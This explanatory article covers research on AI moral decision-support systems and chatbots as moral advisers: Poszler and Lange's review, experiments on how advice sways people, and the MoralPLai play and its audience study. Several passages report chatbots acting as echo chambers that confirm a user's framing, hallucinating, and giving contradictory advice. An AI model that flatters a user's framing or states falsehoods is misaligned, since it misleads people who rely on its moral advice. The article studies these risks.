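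In the participatory version, the doctor has told the tool beforehand to prioritize the chance of survival, so it recommends Ben. This is closer to the doctor's own values, but if those values have since changed or were bad to begin with, the tool only makes the doctor wrong more consistently.

A process-oriented tool shows both prognoses, explains which principle favours which patient, and prompts the doctor for reasons, but does not recommend a choice. It might also point out that the doctor decided a similar case differently last week. The doctor then makes the decision and can explain it to the families.

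This version looks best, and Poszler and Lange advise companies to build process-oriented systems where possible. But they describe such systems as neutral, which seems too generous. Somebody has to choose what appears on the screen, and showing the patients' ages implies that age matters. In an emergency, the doctor may also have no time for questions. The distinction is even harder to apply to a chatbot, which can ask for a user's reasons in one message and tell them what to do in the next.

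One interviewed expert suggested another arrangement, in which the doctor uses the tool as a cross-check. If its answer matches the doctor's, the doctor can be more confident, and if not, the doctor asks a colleague. The expert did not expect this to cause problems.

### Moral deskilling

Moral deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to make moral judgments through lack of practice. Drawing on virtue ethics, the philosopher Shannon Vallor, whom Poszler and Lange cite, argues that people become honest by repeatedly telling the truth, and that other moral abilities need practice too. People who only approve decisions made by software may lose the ability to tell when the software is wrong. Other scholars cited in the review suggest that the loss could spread from work to private life.

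IEAI's *Research brief on responsible design of intelligent decision support systems* raises the same concern and outlines ways to design systems that preserve, and ideally improve, users' ability to make ethical decisions.

Deskilling may not be inevitable. A system that questions its users could give them more practice. Nigel Biggar, who writes on military ethics, argues that soldiers who use AI may lose some physical courage but gain prudence. One interviewed expert thought that people would keep their moral abilities because machines would make moral decisions only in very limited contexts. That argument is reasonable for kidney allocation, but it does not apply to chatbots, which anyone can ask about anything.

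### Experiments on moral advice from chatbots

In one of the few experiments in the review, Ebrahimi and Hassanein gave users of a data analysis tool demographic information about the people in the data, which made the users more likely to recognise the moral side of their task. Krügel and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave contradictory advice on the same dilemma, and that people tended to present the view it had suggested as their own.

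*Justification optional*, a paper in Kiel University's repository, reports a preregistered experiment with 1,269 participants. The researchers varied whether moral advice came with reasons and whether participants believed it came from a chatbot or a human moral advisor. Giving reasons did not make participants accept the advice more readily, whichever advisor they thought they had. The researchers suggest that advice offers people an easy way out of a dilemma.

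This finding casts doubt on one of Poszler and Lange's remedies. They propose that outcome-oriented systems disclose the moral views behind their advice, so that users can check whether they share them. If people accept bare advice just as readily, many may not bother to check. But the finding doesn't rule out the remedy, because the two groups may have differed in how carefully they thought, even though they accepted the advice at equal rates. It is also weak evidence about process-oriented systems, since both groups received advice on what to do.

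Wolff (2026), in *What Should (A)I Do?*, a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, compared AI and human advice in four studies:

- In nine dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others, advice to follow moral rules made people more likely to do so. Utilitarian advice had little effect.
- In twenty everyday dilemmas, both altruistic and selfish advice changed people's decisions.
- When participants received AI and human advice together and the two conflicted, they went by the content and by how helpful they found it, and not by who gave it.
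- When participants decided first and then received opposing advice, they often changed their minds.

AI and human advice did not differ meaningfully in their influence in any of the studies. Together with the Kiel result, this counts against the idea that people defer to chatbots because they think machines are superior. The more likely danger is that chatbots make advice so easy to get. A popular chatbot can give the same bad moral advice to millions of people, far more than a friend could influence.

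Poszler and Lange repeat a claim from earlier literature that users will not act on advice that goes against their moral intuitions. Wolff's last study suggests that this is only partly right. Many participants changed their decisions, though utilitarian advice had a weak effect. The study also suggests that deciding first would only partly protect the doctor from the triage tool's influence, so the colleague is an important part of the expert's proposal.

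Wolff concludes that people use advice as a shortcut to save mental effort. This fits the results, but participants were also more likely to revise a decision when they found the advice helpful. Some may have heard a good argument, and changing one's mind after advice is not in itself a loss of autonomy.

The experiments measured what people decided after receiving advice, not how well they could judge without it later, so the results are not evidence of moral deskilling. Poszler and Lange recommend long-term studies. A good one would give some people a moral advisor for several months, take it away, and compare their judgment with that of people who never had one.

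## A play about AI chatbots and what its audience said

After reviewing decision-support systems in general, Poszler turned to chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT. In her project MoralPLai, she studies them as moral dialogue partners and tries to bring the findings to the public through research-based theatre. In this form of theatre, a playwright works from research material such as interviews. The resulting play, *The Third Voice*, premiered in Munich on 22 May 2025.

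### From television to the stage

The idea for the play came out of the ANDRE project on self-driving cars. Several television stations wanted to make a documentary about the project, and Poszler told IEAI in an interview that this was her first public outreach beyond teaching and conferences. She found it hard to put the work into everyday language. She also concluded that research on responsible AI should reach the wider public, "perhaps even primarily them". While looking for other ways to reach the public, she came across academic work on research-based theatre, which suited her interest in the stage and offered direct contact with an audience.

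The Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab funded MoralPLai as one of 17 projects in its 2024 call on the ethics of large-scale models. According to IEAI's *MoralPLai Introducing Prof. Carys Kresny*, the 17 teams shared almost $1 million. Poszler's Friedrich Schiedel Fellowship and several TUM funds also contributed, and the Klaus Tschira Foundation paid for the research on the audience. IBM sells AI systems, and the team co-hosted an event at IBM's Munich offices, but the play does not promote chatbots.

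The Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab pairs each project with a Notre Dame academic, in this case Carys Kresny, who teaches film, television and theatre. Kresny wrote and directed the play, and Anastasia Aritzi handled communications. Lütge, Betz and Jeffrey Schnapp, a professor of literature at Harvard, were also involved.

Schnapp founded metaLAB, a Harvard unit for experimental work in the digital arts and humanities. Poszler visited it in the spring of 2024 while preparing the project. In IEAI's *Staging AI Ethics*, Schnapp argues that performance lets people think about how AI "feels as well as functions".

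### From interviews to a script

Between December 2024 and February 2025, Poszler interviewed thirteen experts in ethics, psychology and computer science. According to IEAI's *SPT 2025 in Eindhoven*, the experts saw benefits in a chatbot that is available at any hour, keeps the user anonymous and can offer several points of view. Anonymity matters most when people are too ashamed to raise a problem with someone they know.

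The experts also warned that a chatbot can become an echo chamber that keeps confirming what the user already thinks, and that the framing of a question can skew the answer. They said it can "hallucinate", or present false statements as fact, and that responsibility can spread across so many people that nobody is held accountable for a bad decision. Some also raised the risk of moral deskilling, the weakening of people's ability to make moral judgments themselves.

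Their recommendations included moderating content, asking chatbots for more than one perspective, checking the advice against other sources and teaching the public more about AI. Poszler was also left with open questions, such as how far a chatbot should adapt to its user and how years of use would affect human relationships.

Kresny and Poszler began turning the early findings into a play in January 2025, before the interviews were complete. They also drew on published research, regulations and companies' guidelines for responsible AI. Some lines quote the experts word for word. Poszler compares the script to a cross between a play and an academic paper, and the team plans to publish it with citations.

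IEAI reported in 2026 that ChatGPT generated the lines of Aithona, the play's fictional chatbot. This makes the character more realistic, but because the lines were prompted for a play, they may differ from what ChatGPT would tell a patient or a teenager.

### The doctor and her daughter

In the first storyline, a doctor is on trial for relying on Aithona when advising a terminally ill patient who was considering whether to stop treatment. The patient objects to the doctor giving her authority away to the chatbot and trusting it more than her own instinct. The doctor insists that it only supplies information and does not replace her.

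This story is mainly about responsibility and deskilling. It resembles the case of the doctor with a triage tool, except that the patient also has a decision to make. If the doctor defers to the chatbot and the patient defers to the doctor, the chatbot's output may determine the decision without either of them intending it. But the chatbot can also summarise a lot of information quickly, which could help a busy hospital doctor.

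The second storyline follows the doctor's estranged teenage daughter, Ella, who turns to the same chatbot for emotional support. "Life sucks. Give me five reasons why you agree," she tells it. Her prompt is an example of framing, because a chatbot that does as she asks will only make her more certain that life is bad. The main benefit the experts named was that Aithona is available when no person is, and Ella's story shows how that can help a lonely teenager.

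In the courtroom scenes, witnesses testify about how companies design chatbots and whose values go into them. They also raise problems such as biased training data and manipulated content filters. The characters include an engineer, a company representative and a "philosopher-scientist".

The play ends without a verdict. Aithona asks, "How should we proceed?", the actors turn to the audience, and the stage goes dark. The team then polled the audience on who was responsible in the two stories, putting the spectators in the judge's position.

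According to IEAI, more than 250 people attended the premiere at the Amerikahaus, a centre for transatlantic relations. Before the play, they could listen to clips from the experts and stick notes on two mirrors, one about the risks and opportunities of moral advice from chatbots and the other about responsible development and use. Afterwards, Poszler chaired a discussion with Kresny, Aritzi, the theatre researcher George Belliveau and Edmond Awad. Awad is known for the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected millions of people's moral decisions.

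### Poszler's own view of chatbots

Poszler named several favourite lines, including one in which Aithona tells the user that it responds within its parameters "and your framing". She calls a chatbot's behaviour "at its core, human-determined" because developers build the system, people wrote most of the text it learned from, and the user words the prompt. She concludes that people have to accept responsibility for the results.

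This is a good reason not to blame the machine, but it doesn't settle which people to blame. A company has far more control over what a chatbot tells Ella than Ella does. If everybody who shaped an answer is responsible for it, responsibility may become as diffuse as the experts feared. At a panel in 2026, Benjamin Lange, Poszler's co-author on the review of decision-support systems, wanted to hold developers to account, above all companies that market companion apps as equivalent to mental health treatment.

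Poszler accepts a chatbot as one source of information as long as the user does the thinking and makes the decision. She contrasts the doctor, who says she uses chatbots this way, with the engineer's warning to "stop outsourcing your brain". But the doctor is the defendant, and people don't always know how much advice has swayed them. Many of Wolff's participants changed their minds when the advice contradicted their view.

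In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied more ordinary conversations in a randomised trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with the chatbot GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. They may have had good reasons to follow it, and the advice rarely broke safety guidelines. Still, many people seem to treat a chatbot as an adviser, not just as somewhere to look things up.

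Poszler also worries that the public is taking up chatbots faster than people are learning to use them properly. In IEAI's *MoralPLai January in a Nutshell* (2025), she quotes people on Reddit and Quora who wondered whether it was concerning that they relied on ChatGPT for emotional support. She says that developers did not originally intend chatbots for this, and that chatbots work by statistical patterns "rather than genuine comprehension". Researchers disagree about whether language models understand anything, but her warning holds either way, because people can also rely too heavily on an adviser that understands them. Her point about developers' intentions is becoming less true as companies sell chatbots specifically as companions.

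The chatbots also changed while Poszler was studying them. Experts in the early interviews told her that certain models gave rather one-sided advice. After updates, the same prompts produced a wider range of views, and the team kept revising its findings. Poszler reports this as an observation, without figures. If this holds up, newer chatbots have moved closer to the "process-oriented" systems that she and Lange recommend, at least in showing alternatives. A study of chatbot advice can therefore go out of date before it is published, which is presumably why she wants a standard test that researchers could repeat over time.

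In a guest lecture at Ingolstadt University of Applied Sciences, Poszler distinguished several roles AI can play in moral behaviour, including role model, adviser, partner and delegate. IEAI reported that she showed the students one of the court scenes as a case to discuss.

### What the audience research can support

Before the premiere, Poszler wrote in her abstract for the conference ETHICOMP (2025) that researchers often neglect to evaluate arts projects of this kind. She argued that unless they measure "the actual knowledge gained by the audience", the contribution to AI literacy "remains merely an assumption".

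She planned to survey and interview people after the play, using methods adapted from a study of a Canadian play about returning soldiers, which Belliveau had co-written. The questions covered how people's understanding and awareness of chatbots as moral advisers had changed, whether theatre was a good way to teach them about AI, and what features they wanted chatbots to have. The survey listed statements for people to rate by how much they agreed, and left room for comments.

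Poszler's poster *From stage to society* (2026) reports 141 responses to a poll right after the play, 44 to a survey a few weeks later, and interviews with 21 people a few months later. More than 250 people attended, so the participation rates were at most 56%, 18% and 8%.

Most survey respondents considered theatre an effective way to raise awareness of the responsible design and use of chatbots, according to IEAI's *ETHICOMP 2025 in Lisbon* (2025). They also said the play had deepened their understanding of the possible consequences and the different views on the subject. Some, however, neither agreed nor disagreed that they had left with more information than they came with.

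Poszler suggests that these people already knew a lot. About a third of the audience worked in academia and most had at least a master's degree, and the interviews confirmed that many had studied or worked on responsible AI. This explanation is plausible, but the play may instead have moved people without telling them much, and the survey can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Audience members described the play as intense and its characters as easy to relate to. One called the play a "door opener" compared with a scientific paper, which few people would take the time to read. Audience members worried about manipulation, children's access, hidden bias and the loss of critical thinking. One thought individual responsibility and moral character mattered more than regulation.

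Their takeaways for personal use were practical:

- Tell the chatbot to ask questions instead of giving answers.
- Ask it for several perspectives.
- Check what it says and think it over.
- Go to a person for moral guidance, either instead of the chatbot or as well.

Some of the audience's advice closely matches what the experts had recommended, so the play may well have conveyed their message. But many audience members could have given the same advice before seeing it.

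Poszler's plan included no survey before the play and no comparison group. The closest thing to a baseline is the notes on the mirrors, which people wrote while surrounded by quotations from the experts. Admission was free, but people had to register for an evening in English about AI ethics, so the audience was already interested. Friends and family of the team also attended. Those who answered a survey weeks later were probably more interested than the rest of the audience, and the interviewees may have been the most interested.

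The results show that the play engaged some well-educated people who were already curious about AI, and that a few could still discuss it months later, but not how much anyone learned or whether a good lecture would have worked as well. By the standard in Poszler's abstract, the effect on AI literacy is still largely an assumption. A short quiz before and after the play would have been a better test. Her proposals for next time, such as reaching out to particular audiences and providing a glossary, would at least help the play reach people who aren't already interested in AI.

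The team also held a debriefing the day after the premiere, where participants praised the play's emotional impact and called it a proof of concept. IEAI's *Debriefing Session At TUM Think Tank* shows that most of them had worked on the play or spoken at the event, so their praise is weak evidence of what the wider audience thought.

### A research brief, a courtroom show and a documentary

MoralPLai also surveyed experts from various disciplines and regions in March and April 2025. IEAI's *Conversations With And About AI Chatbots* introduces the resulting research brief, which covers whether people can trust chatbots as moral advisers, what safeguards they need, and how art could help explain the science. This survey was separate from the thirteen interviews and the audience research.

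In June 2025, the team went to *The Jury Experience*, a commercial show in Munich in which the audience votes on a fictional trial. That day's case was about who was responsible for an accident involving a self-driving car. According to IEAI's *The MoralPLai Team Steps into the Courtroom with The Jury Experience*, Poszler and Aritzi attended, Aritzi found some of the votes surprising, and both got ideas for their own play. Secret München (2026), an events site promoting the show, calls the visit a "live experiment" on how people assign blame, but IEAI mentions no research design or data, so it was probably an outing and not a study.

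On 20 May 2026, the team returned to the Amerikahaus to show a roughly 30-minute documentary about the making of the play, with rehearsal footage and audience reactions. In the discussion afterwards, Eva Riekenbrauck, who had played Ella, said that her peers increasingly consulted chatbots about relationships and moral dilemmas, though she knew nobody as dependent as her character. Lange said that companies consult ethicists more often than before but rarely give them the power to decide. He also knew of cases where ethical reflection had led a company to stop developing a product. Audience members asked whether chatbots should break off a conversation that feeds a user's anxiety, or refer the user to a person.

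Poszler said she hoped for new productions in Germany, a German-language version, and use of the play in universities and theatre schools. She also wants developers to take the audience's suggestions seriously. IEAI gave no dates for any of this.

The academic results are taking longer. In her interview after the premiere, Poszler said that the team planned to publish three articles in 2026: the expert interviews, the script and the audience study. IEAI's *MoralPLai* (2025) had already described the interview findings as published in academic journals, but the only research output it lists is the brief. After the documentary's premiere in May 2026, the script was still due to appear "soon", and neither of the other two articles seems to have come out. Other researchers have only summaries of the interviews and the audience study so far.
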